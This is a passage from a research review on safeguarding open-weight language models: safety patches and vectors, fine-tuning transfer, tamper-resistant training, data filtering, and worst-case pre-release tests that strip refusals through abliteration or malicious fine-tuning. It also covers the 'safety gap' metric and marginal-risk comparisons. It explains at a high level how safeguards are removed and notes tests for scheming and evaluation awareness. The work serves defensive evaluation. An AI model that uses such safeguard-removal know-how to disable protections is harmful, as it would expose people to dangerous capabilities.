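In every family, the patched models refused more harmless requests, and the increase was greater in the larger models. For Qwen3.5-27B, it outweighed the gains in safety, at least if all four qualities count equally. The smallest family showed no change in general ability, but this is not very reassuring because the original Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 on that measure and its derivatives averaged 7.3, so they had little ability to lose.

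The averages also hide failures. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. In the Qwen3-1.7B family, fine-tuning had barely changed resistance to harmful requests, but the score for accepting harmless ones had fallen from 46.4 to 26.3. These models were already refusing too much, so a patch that strengthens refusal is the wrong fix. A user therefore needs to measure what fine-tuning has changed before applying the patch.

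Some of the added refusals of harmless requests may be avoidable. Han and Takahashi originally drew their harmless prompts from tests of over-refusal and general ability. When they used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, the patch raised one Qwen derivative's acceptance of harmless requests by 4.5 points rather than lowering it by 4.2, but the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

All of these figures are rough. The three judges agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of answers, and for the small models, using only one judge could change a measured safety gain into a loss. The prompts used to find the direction came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, and the tests included no attacks adapted to the patch. Han and Takahashi also warn that people could misuse published safety directions to weaken models, and they propose a staged release.

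### Adding a safety vector

An older approach treats safety training as the difference between two sets of weights. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced RESTA, which subtracts the weights of an unsafe copy from those of the safety-trained model. The result is a *safety vector* with one number for every weight. Adding it to a fine-tuned model is meant to restore the safety lost in fine-tuning. Adding and subtracting weights in this way is called task arithmetic.

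Han and Takahashi compared RESTA with their own patch on the eight Llama-3.2-1B models. RESTA raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.9 points, less than the patch's 8.5, but it also raised acceptance of harmless requests by 1.6. The two methods had the same overall average. A third method, SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's activations while it runs, improved safety by 5.8 points but cut acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8.

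A safety vector can interfere with the skill the user trained the model for. To try to limit this, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, first shrink the whole vector to a tenth of the length of the change that fine-tuning made. They then shrink it further in each layer where its main directions overlap with those of the fine-tuning change.

Wu and colleagues applied their vector to the attention layers of three derivatives of Llama 3 8B:

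| Derivative | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.9% | -4.2 points |
| Maths | 47.1% | 0.9% | -1.9 points |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 0.3% | -3.6 points |

RESTA did much worse in these tests. It raised the medical model's unsafe answers to 23.3% and lowered the maths model's accuracy by 15.4 points. This conflicts with Han and Takahashi's fairly favourable result, but the two groups used different models, and the strength of the vector matters a lot. Wu and colleagues' own method was less complete on a Mistral derivative, where it cut unsafe answers from 64.8% to 15.0%. Their two main scores, unsafe answers and task accuracy, don't measure whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which was the main drawback of the Safety Direction Adapter.

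### Carrying fine-tuning over to a new version

The same arithmetic can move fine-tuning from one version to the next. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, take the old fine-tuned model, subtract the old base model and add the difference to the new base model:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned − old base).

With only three weights, the calculation might look like this:

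| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 0.50 | -0.20 | 0.10 |
| Old fine-tuned model | 0.53 | -0.25 | 0.10 |
| Difference | +0.03 | -0.05 | 0.00 |
| New base model | 0.52 | -0.18 | 0.07 |
| New base model plus difference | 0.55 | -0.23 | 0.07 |

Lin and colleagues transferred Meta's post-training from Llama 3.0 8B to the base model of Llama 3.1 8B without any further training, so the method takes almost no compute. The base model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

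Both versions need the same architecture, because every value in the weight difference must have a counterpart in the new model. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personalised models on phones, describes an upgrade that breaks this condition. The new base model has fewer layers, three in four of them use a different attention mechanism, and its larger vocabulary assigns different IDs to tokens, so the old LoRA weights cannot be applied to it.

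Adding the difference can fail even when the architectures match, because the units inside a neural network have no fixed order. Two models trained separately could learn the same feature but store it in different places. If the new model in the example stored in weight 2 what the old one stored in weight 1, the change of +0.03 would be added to the wrong weight. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) tries to solve this by reordering the difference to match the new model before adding it.

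Lin and colleagues tested how close the two models have to be for the transfer to work. They took five checkpoints (saved copies) from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2 7B, and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 maths examples. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, the second on higher-quality and more specialised text. When they added the fine-tuning difference from a checkpoint midway through the second stage, the final checkpoint scored 77.1% on the maths test GSM8K, compared with 75.5% when it was fine-tuned directly. But adding the difference from an early first-stage checkpoint lowered the final checkpoint's starting score of 65.5% to 19.6%. The transfer can therefore badly damage a model's performance even when both checkpoints share an architecture and come from the same training run.

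They suggest that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that any weighted average of their weights also performs well. Other studies of version changes report similar limits. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached LoRA weights made for Llama-3.1-8B to several later modifications of that model, and every combination performed worse than the original one. More elaborate methods adjust the weight difference to fit the new model. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a handful of labelled examples to remove the parts of the difference that conflict with the new model. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) can map a weight difference from one model to another of different width and depth, and reports that earlier transfer methods fell well short of direct fine-tuning.

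Lin and colleagues' main tests cover knowledge, maths, reasoning and following instructions, but not refusals. Evidence on safety comes mostly from related models rather than successive versions:

- *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) exchanged safety vectors between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which have the same internal width. Both models became safer, and the smaller one gained more from the larger model's vector than from its own.
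- *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained protective LoRA weights on base models and moved them to the finished models built from those bases. They worked about as well as LoRA weights trained directly on the finished models, except against attacks spread over several turns of conversation.
- *SafeGene* (2026) presents a safety adapter that is reusable across fine-tuned models with compatible architectures, but it needs a small readjustment for each one.
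- *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) uses a trained "translator" to make unsafe LoRA weights safe, and each base model needs its own translator.

Small safety changes can therefore transfer between closely related models. This makes it plausible that safety training would carry over from one revision to the next, but doesn't establish that it would.

### Transferring or repeating the safety training

The alternative to transfer is to rerun the safety training on the new base model, using the original data. The Llama results suggest that retraining can achieve more than transfer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the new base model with the old post-training transferred to it scored 29.9%, close to the old finished model's 28.8% and far below the 50.3% that Meta reached with new post-training. Transfer carried over what the old training had taught, but not Meta's later improvements. If safety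 training behaves the same way, a transferred version will keep its predecessor's gaps, including vulnerability to any attacks the old training didn't cover.

Repeating the training lets the developer add examples of new attacks, and the updates fit the new model because they are computed on it. But outsiders rarely have the training data. If they want to apply Z.ai's safety training to another base model, they can only subtract Z.ai's base weights from its trained weights, which requires Z.ai to have published the matching base model. Users who did their own fine-tuning can rerun it because they have the data.

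Developers can also transfer weights and then fine-tune as usual. Lin and colleagues found that this took fewer steps and generally gave better results than fine-tuning the new base model directly. Even the combination that had fallen to 19.6% recovered to 78.6%. It is an open question whether refusals recover as well as maths performance does.

Neither route makes the old safety results apply to the new model, so it needs a regression test like any other new version. The failures described so far suggest paying particular attention to refusals of harmless requests, which repairs tend to increase, and to performance on the user's own task, which transferred weights can reduce. Dangerous capabilities also need retesting, because a new base model may contain more knowledge than the old one, so each failure to refuse could do more harm.

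A badly failed transfer is easy to notice because the model performs poorly at everything. A new model that stayed fluent and skilled but lost some of its refusals would be more dangerous, and the user would probably miss this in a quick trial.

### Safeguards that hold up to a stated budget

All the methods so far assume that the person modifying the model wants it to stay safe. A durable safeguard is built into the model to survive a stated amount of modification by someone who doesn't share that goal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

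Durability therefore depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose that a tester sets a level of dangerous ability that a modified model must not reach. The durability of the safeguard is then

D = the lowest cost of any attack that reaches that level,

where the cost can be training steps, tokens of data, computation or money. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks. The cheapest successful one gives an upper limit on D, and a cheaper attack may still exist. If every attack fails, the test covers only those attacks at those budgets. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that developers have to fix their defence before release, whereas attackers choose their training budget afterwards.

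One way to increase durability is *tamper-resistant training*. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how a well-known version called TAR works. In each round, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals. The developer then changes the weights from before the attack so that the attacked model will prefer refusals. In simplified form, training minimises

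average harm after simulated attacks + λ × loss of usefulness.

The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the model's answers and internal activations on harmless text close to the original model's. Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, leaving it useless to the attacker.

Tests in 2026, including those by Kuo and colleagues and in *A Few Steps Further*, found several published defences weaker than first reported. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the best tamper-resistant "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, can resist several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Defences are hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models.

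### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Removing the wrapper exposes them again. If a model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to teach that material to the model.

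The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and UK AISI. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of this material. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The exact point of failure is therefore uncertain, but the *Singapore Consensus* describes the filtered models as more than ten times as resistant as those protected only after pretraining.

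Computation is a small part of what makes ten thousand steps of training difficult for an attacker. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training a model of this size on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one modern data-centre chip could do in roughly nine hours. It is probably harder to collect hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text and judge whether the model has learned it correctly. Filtering of this kind could stop a casual user, but it is unlikely to stop a well-equipped group for long.

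Two later studies suggest that developers can make filtered knowledge even harder to restore. The protein study removed data on viral proteins when training models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that the knowledge was harder to restore in larger models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that push the model away from the unwanted material during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. To match an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved as models grew.

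Casper and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. They conclude from the research so far that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has not produced durable safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or answering harmful requests, or for very narrow scientific topics. One implementation was ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Offensive hacking is a difficult case because defenders need so much of the same knowledge.

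*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with dual-use knowledge but still considers filtering the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. A filtered model could presumably still use dangerous text supplied by a person or a search tool, since filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how well all these techniques work in the real world as an evidence gap, though major developers have begun to use them.

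### What a revision inherits

A developer revising a model may reuse the expensive pretraining and change only the post-training. The developer can continue training the finished predecessor or repeat post-training from the base model. The entries in this table are inferences from how each safeguard works, not test results.

| Safeguard | Revision built on the finished predecessor | Revision built on the same base model |
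|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | Inherited if all later training data is also filtered | Inherited on the same condition |
| Safety training | Partly inherited, but further training may weaken it | Has to be repeated or transferred |
| Tamper-resistant training | Uncertain, so the developer has to repeat the attack tests | Has to be repeated |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Best extracted again | Best extracted again |

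Filtering is the safeguard most likely to survive a revision, subject to the condition in the table. The *Deep Ignorance* tests used 305 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models. If a developer extends pretraining with ordinary web text, even a small share of unfiltered material could restore some of the missing knowledge, although a model probably learns less from thinly spread text than from concentrated text. A revision also inherits any dangerous knowledge that its predecessor picked up in pretraining, and Casper and colleagues note that such knowledge is hard to remove later. A developer that didn't filter the first time has to wait until the next full pretraining run to do so.

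Tamper resistance is harder to predict. The developer tunes it to one set of weights, and every revision changes those weights. The simulated attacks used to train the safeguard consist of harmful training, so it might survive ordinary post-training. Only a new test at the full attack budget can show whether it did. For a small model, extracting a new safety direction takes one or two minutes on a single older chip, so developers have little reason to rely on the old one.

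Developers don't always disclose how they made a revision. When the weights are open, outsiders can get a good indication by comparing the two versions' weights. Weights from separate pretraining runs should look unrelated, while those from a shared run should differ only slightly in most places. For V4 Pro 0424 and 0813, this comparison would suggest which column of the table applies and whether adding an old weight difference to the new model is worth trying.

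## Testing a model with its safeguards removed before release

In a *worst-case test*, a tester removes a model's safeguards or trains it to strengthen its dangerous abilities, then measures what it can do. These tests matter most for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Few developers have reported running such tests before a release, and those few made different assumptions about the attacker.

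### Why test a modified model

The argument for worst-case tests has four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can modify them and remove the refusals.
2. Some people will do this, and some of them will publish the result.
3. The developer cannot recall the weights after release.
4. Tests of the original model don't show what a modified copy would do.

If all four are true, the developer has to test a modified copy of the model to learn the full risk of releasing it. The test has to happen before release, while the result can still change the decision.

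Removing safeguards is cheap even for a large model. In *Open weights, no brakes*, an article about Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Vonk (2026) puts the cost for that model at about $1,200. Resistance to jailbreaks does not prevent the removal of safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, cautions that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

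The 1.73 million downloads of the "uncensored" Qwen3.8-27B suggest that people also use the modified copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists for testing such copies before people use them.

A model can score very differently once its safeguards are removed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on a set of biology questions. The original scored zero because it refused to answer, while a modified copy scored above the estimate for human experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment should therefore cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

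### Objections and replies

Worst-case tests can be expensive. Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computation, more than many developers could spend on a safety test. But they found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, so a much cheaper test would probably have revealed most of it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides free software for the cheaper kind of test. On a server with eight high-end chips, the software can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters. Larger models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro need more engineering, though a developer that trained one has the hardware.

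Only one skilled person needs to retrain a model, because everyone else can download the result. This weakens the objection, made by some developers, that a realistic attacker would probably lack the skill. The skilled person need not be malicious either. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model heavily and then releases the weights for others to build on. OpenAI's study did not cover that case. The objection is stronger against the most elaborate tests, because an attacker with the skill and money those tests require could start from any open-weight model and would probably choose the most capable.

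A third worry is that publishing a worst-case test helps attackers, by teaching them the method or showing them which model is worth modifying. Wallace and colleagues shared only general information about their method and kept the modified weights private. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. However, a half-hearted attempt to train up a model's abilities produces a reassuring result, and outsiders can't recognise this without details of the method. One compromise is to show the details to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI did with METR.

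A "worst-case test" is also less thorough than its name suggests. Like a test of a durable safeguard, it covers only the modifications that the tester tried, and Casper and colleagues regard the choice of modifications as an open problem. Good results therefore warrant caution, but the test is still worth running because testing only the original model underestimates the danger even more.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

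OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues studied the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. The study covered biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

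Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made one copy of the model that almost never refused a request but kept its general abilities. It then trained other copies to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. The biology copy practised with a web browser, and the cybersecurity copy practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a large budget, technical expertise and good training infrastructure who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

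Wallace and colleagues tested whether a modified copy could reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. They compared the biology copy with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests, which OpenAI had placed below High. They also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

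| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
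| Tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser |

The extra training barely improved cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

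The study also tested one of OpenAI's precautions, which was to cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining gpt-oss. The cut apparently gave little protection, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified copies did not reach High in either area. OpenAI then released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision.

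The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the others. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because their training data was fairly small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also tested a near-final checkpoint rather than the released weights. They describe its abilities as similar to the released model's, but a hash of the tested files would not match the download.

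### What the outside review added

METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered six recommendations urgent and classed five of them as implemented and one as partly addressed.

One of METR's urgent recommendations was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could matter a great deal to whether OpenAI classed gpt-oss as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

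OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, to publish clear criteria for the High level. It replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement. It later added that it has preset internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them with METR. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI judged the modified gpt-oss to be below High, but they cannot check how close it came.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's public account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an unpublished draft, and METR says that its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

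The study's comparisons with other models soon became outdated, especially in cybersecurity. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The assumption that fine-tuning would add little is much less safe for a model with those abilities than for one that failed on every simulated network.

### What other developers have done

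Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would adopt their approach, but few have reported doing so. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Meta chose not to fine-tune its Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. The model's technical report, *CWM* (2025), had already summarised the tests. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles with ten attempts at each, and the other three models solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to raise risks beyond those of existing open models.

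Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its evaluation because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It acknowledged that a more comprehensive evaluation would include such fine-tuning and planned to add it in future reports. In some of the puzzles, models gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack, which Meta thinks may be an effect of safety training. Removing that training could therefore raise the scores.

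The assumption about attackers is weak, because a user without expertise can download a copy that an expert has modified. Meta's conclusion may still be right, because the Code World Model did no better overall than the other three models, which attackers can also fine-tune. But Meta did not test whether fine-tuning would improve the Code World Model more than the others. The Code World Model is also cheaper to retrain than Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, because it is much smaller.

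Thinking Machines, an American company, went further with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that it released in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The internal evaluations covered dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Each outside organisation had a different area:

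- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested weapons-related and cyber capabilities.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness.

Thinking Machines also used variants of Inkling with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. At Inkling's launch, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company would release the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, after testing. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates that release to 30 July, 15 days after Inkling, so waiting for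 tests need not delay a release for long.

A developer doesn't need a large company's budget to do this kind of testing, as Swiss public research institutions showed with Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes manual tests of every release candidate. In scenarios with malicious users, the team also tested "abliterated" copies, which had their refusals removed, to check whether dangerous capabilities were absent or only hidden by the safety training. The team's safety lead then recommended whether to release.

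In the weapons tests, the team assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. It excluded nuclear and biological weapons because these need specialised equipment or materials, and argued that such tests matter more for frontier models. The modified copies produced realistic-looking instructions, but none that the team examined was sufficient by itself or went beyond what was already on the web. The models refused less often in Serbian, included as a less common language, than in the other languages tested. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, found the models of limited use for hacking, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. Two Swiss government bodies also received early access.

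| Model | Tested without refusals | Dangerous abilities trained up |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity |
| Code World Model | No | No |
| Inkling | Yes | Yes, in a worst-case fine-tuning study |
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes, in malicious-use scenarios | None reported |

Removing only a model's refusals shows what capabilities it already has, while training it further gives some idea of what an attacker could add. The simpler test may be enough for Apertus, because its modified copies were far from useful. It would be less reassuring for a model whose modified copies were almost useful.

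A broader review suggests that most developers do much less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open-weight ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4. Of the 37 model families they checked, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four and most met none. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this review and the paper by Casper and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. The review also predates Inkling.

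### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues give a name to the difference that worst-case tests reveal. The *safety gap* is a model's dangerous performance without safeguards minus its performance with them. Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with correct expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish. They therefore estimate dangerous performance as

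effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing.

Suppose a small model has 55% accuracy, and removing its safeguards raises compliance from 4% to 90%. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.02 to 0.50, a gap of about 0.47. With the same compliance figures, a large model with 85% accuracy goes from 0.03 to 0.77, a gap of about 0.73. These accuracies are close to those that Dombrowski and colleagues measured on biology questions for the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, with 1 and 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while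 modified ones complied with up to 95%.

The gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size in both families tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. This follows almost directly from the findings that larger models had more knowledge and that removing safeguards barely changed a model's knowledge but raised compliance at every size. With safeguards in place, the score stayed low and roughly constant as models grew, so testing only the original models would have missed the growing risk.

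For a release decision, a model's score without safeguards is more informative than the gap between its scores with and without them. A small gap can mean that the model was already unsafe before modification, and a model with no safeguards would have a gap of zero. Llama-3.3-70B complied with dangerous requests much more often than its relatives even before modification, which narrows its gap.

The estimate can also exaggerate the danger. Guessing on WMDP gets a quarter of the answers right, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25. The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. The modified copies of Apertus complied with requests but gave instructions that weren't good enough to use, which a measure based on compliance and multiple-choice knowledge could miss. Some ways of removing safeguards also damage the model.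 Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models, while refusal ablation had little effect.

The tested models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, came out in 2024, and Alibaba has since moved several generations on, to Qwen4. None of the tested models had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The pattern will probably continue in newer models as long as larger models contain more knowledge and fine-tuning can still remove refusals, but the size of the gap needs to be measured again.

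### What to repeat for a minor revision

A worst-case result may not hold for a later release, even if the developer changes only the post-training and the knowledge from pretraining stays the same. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training, in a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 exploitation tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so in none. A difference of about four tasks could be partly luck, but Z.ai itself said when announcing the model that it had "emergent cyber capabilities".

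In effect, Z.ai's post-training was a much larger version of a worst-case test on the GLM-5.2 base model. OpenAI's additional cyber training hardly improved gpt-oss, so a similar test of GLM-5.2 might also have found little. A worst-case test can cover future revisions that need no more training and no better data than the tester used, but a developer's next round of post-training may well use more training and better data.

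Which tests need repeating depends on what the developer changed. The following table is an inference from how the tests work, and no study has checked it.

| Change in the revision | Tests to repeat | Results that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | Safeguard and propensity evaluations | Worst-case results, after a brief capability check |
| Compression only | Safeguard and propensity evaluations | Worst-case results, since compression rarely adds ability |
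| Post-training for skills such as coding | Safeguard and propensity evaluations, and worst-case tests of related skills, such as hacking | Worst-case results for specialised knowledge, after a brief check |
| New tools or types of input | All tests that could involve them | Results for tasks that do not use them |
| More pretraining or a new base model | Everything | None |

By this table, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would need new worst-case tests in at least cybersecurity, because DeepSeek describes it as much better at long tasks with software tools. Apertus 1.5 needed a full set of worst-case tests because its developers continued the pretraining of Apertus 1.0 with trillions of additional tokens and added image and audio input.

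Whether a revised model needs a new worst-case test also depends on how close the previous version came to a dangerous level of capability. In cybersecurity, the modified gpt-oss could not complete any simulated attack without hints, so a small improvement would probably not have made it dangerous. In biology, it came close to o3, which was near the High level. A revision of gpt-oss would therefore need a new worst-case test in biology after a much smaller change than in cybersecurity.

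To limit costs, developers can first remove the refusals from both the old and the new weights and run the same capability tests on each. The more expensive fine-tuning study is worth repeating if the new copy scores clearly higher or the old one was already near the limit.

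## Judging a release by comparison with models already available

Before releasing their weights, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines all compared their models with ones that people could already download. Such comparisons estimate *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. If S is the set of available models and R(S) is the harm to expect from them, the marginal risk of releasing a candidate c is

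R(S with c added) − R(S).

A model's marginal risk depends on which models are already available. It can be near zero for a dangerous model if thousands of copies of an equally dangerous one already exist, and higher for a less dangerous model that is the first of its kind. Nobody can measure marginal risk directly, so developers run the same capability tests on the candidate and on existing *reference models*, and check whether the candidate is notably more capable.

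### The case for comparison

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any open-weight model still in circulation, and will presumably pick the best one for the job. If a new model is no better for that purpose, releasing it gives the attacker nothing new. Withholding it would add almost no safety, since people still have copies of the older model, and the developer would give up the benefits of openness.

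DeepSeek described the benefits of open weights in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. As 程 (2026) summarises the policy in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, open weights speed up research, support economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Organisations can keep their data on their own machines, and defenders can adapt a model to their needs instead of depending entirely on closed systems. Hugging Face used an open-weight model in this way when it investigated its break-in. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI could become concentrated in a few companies.

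The economic benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science initiatives are worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy and that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Neither figure is about AI models, and they acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

Comparing two models can also give a useful result when a tester's software is poor. The software will probably lower both models' scores, but their ranking may still be right. A judgment about whether one model gives novices meaningful help with a weapon depends on that model's own score, so the same software could make it wrong.

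Marginal risk can be negative. Concordia AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 safer overall than 0424, so an ordinary user who switched probably reduced the total risk a little, though a malicious user would have no reason to switch. A developer that assessed only the new model's own risk would miss this reduction.

But the comparison has to apply to the benefits as well. If an equally capable model is already available, researchers can study it and companies can run it locally, so another adds little for them too. The developer might argue that its model is cheaper, smaller or easier to adapt, but those qualities may help attackers just as much, in which case the older model was not equivalent. The argument is stronger for qualities that matter mainly to honest users, such as a permissive licence or good documentation.

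### Whether the older model is a real substitute

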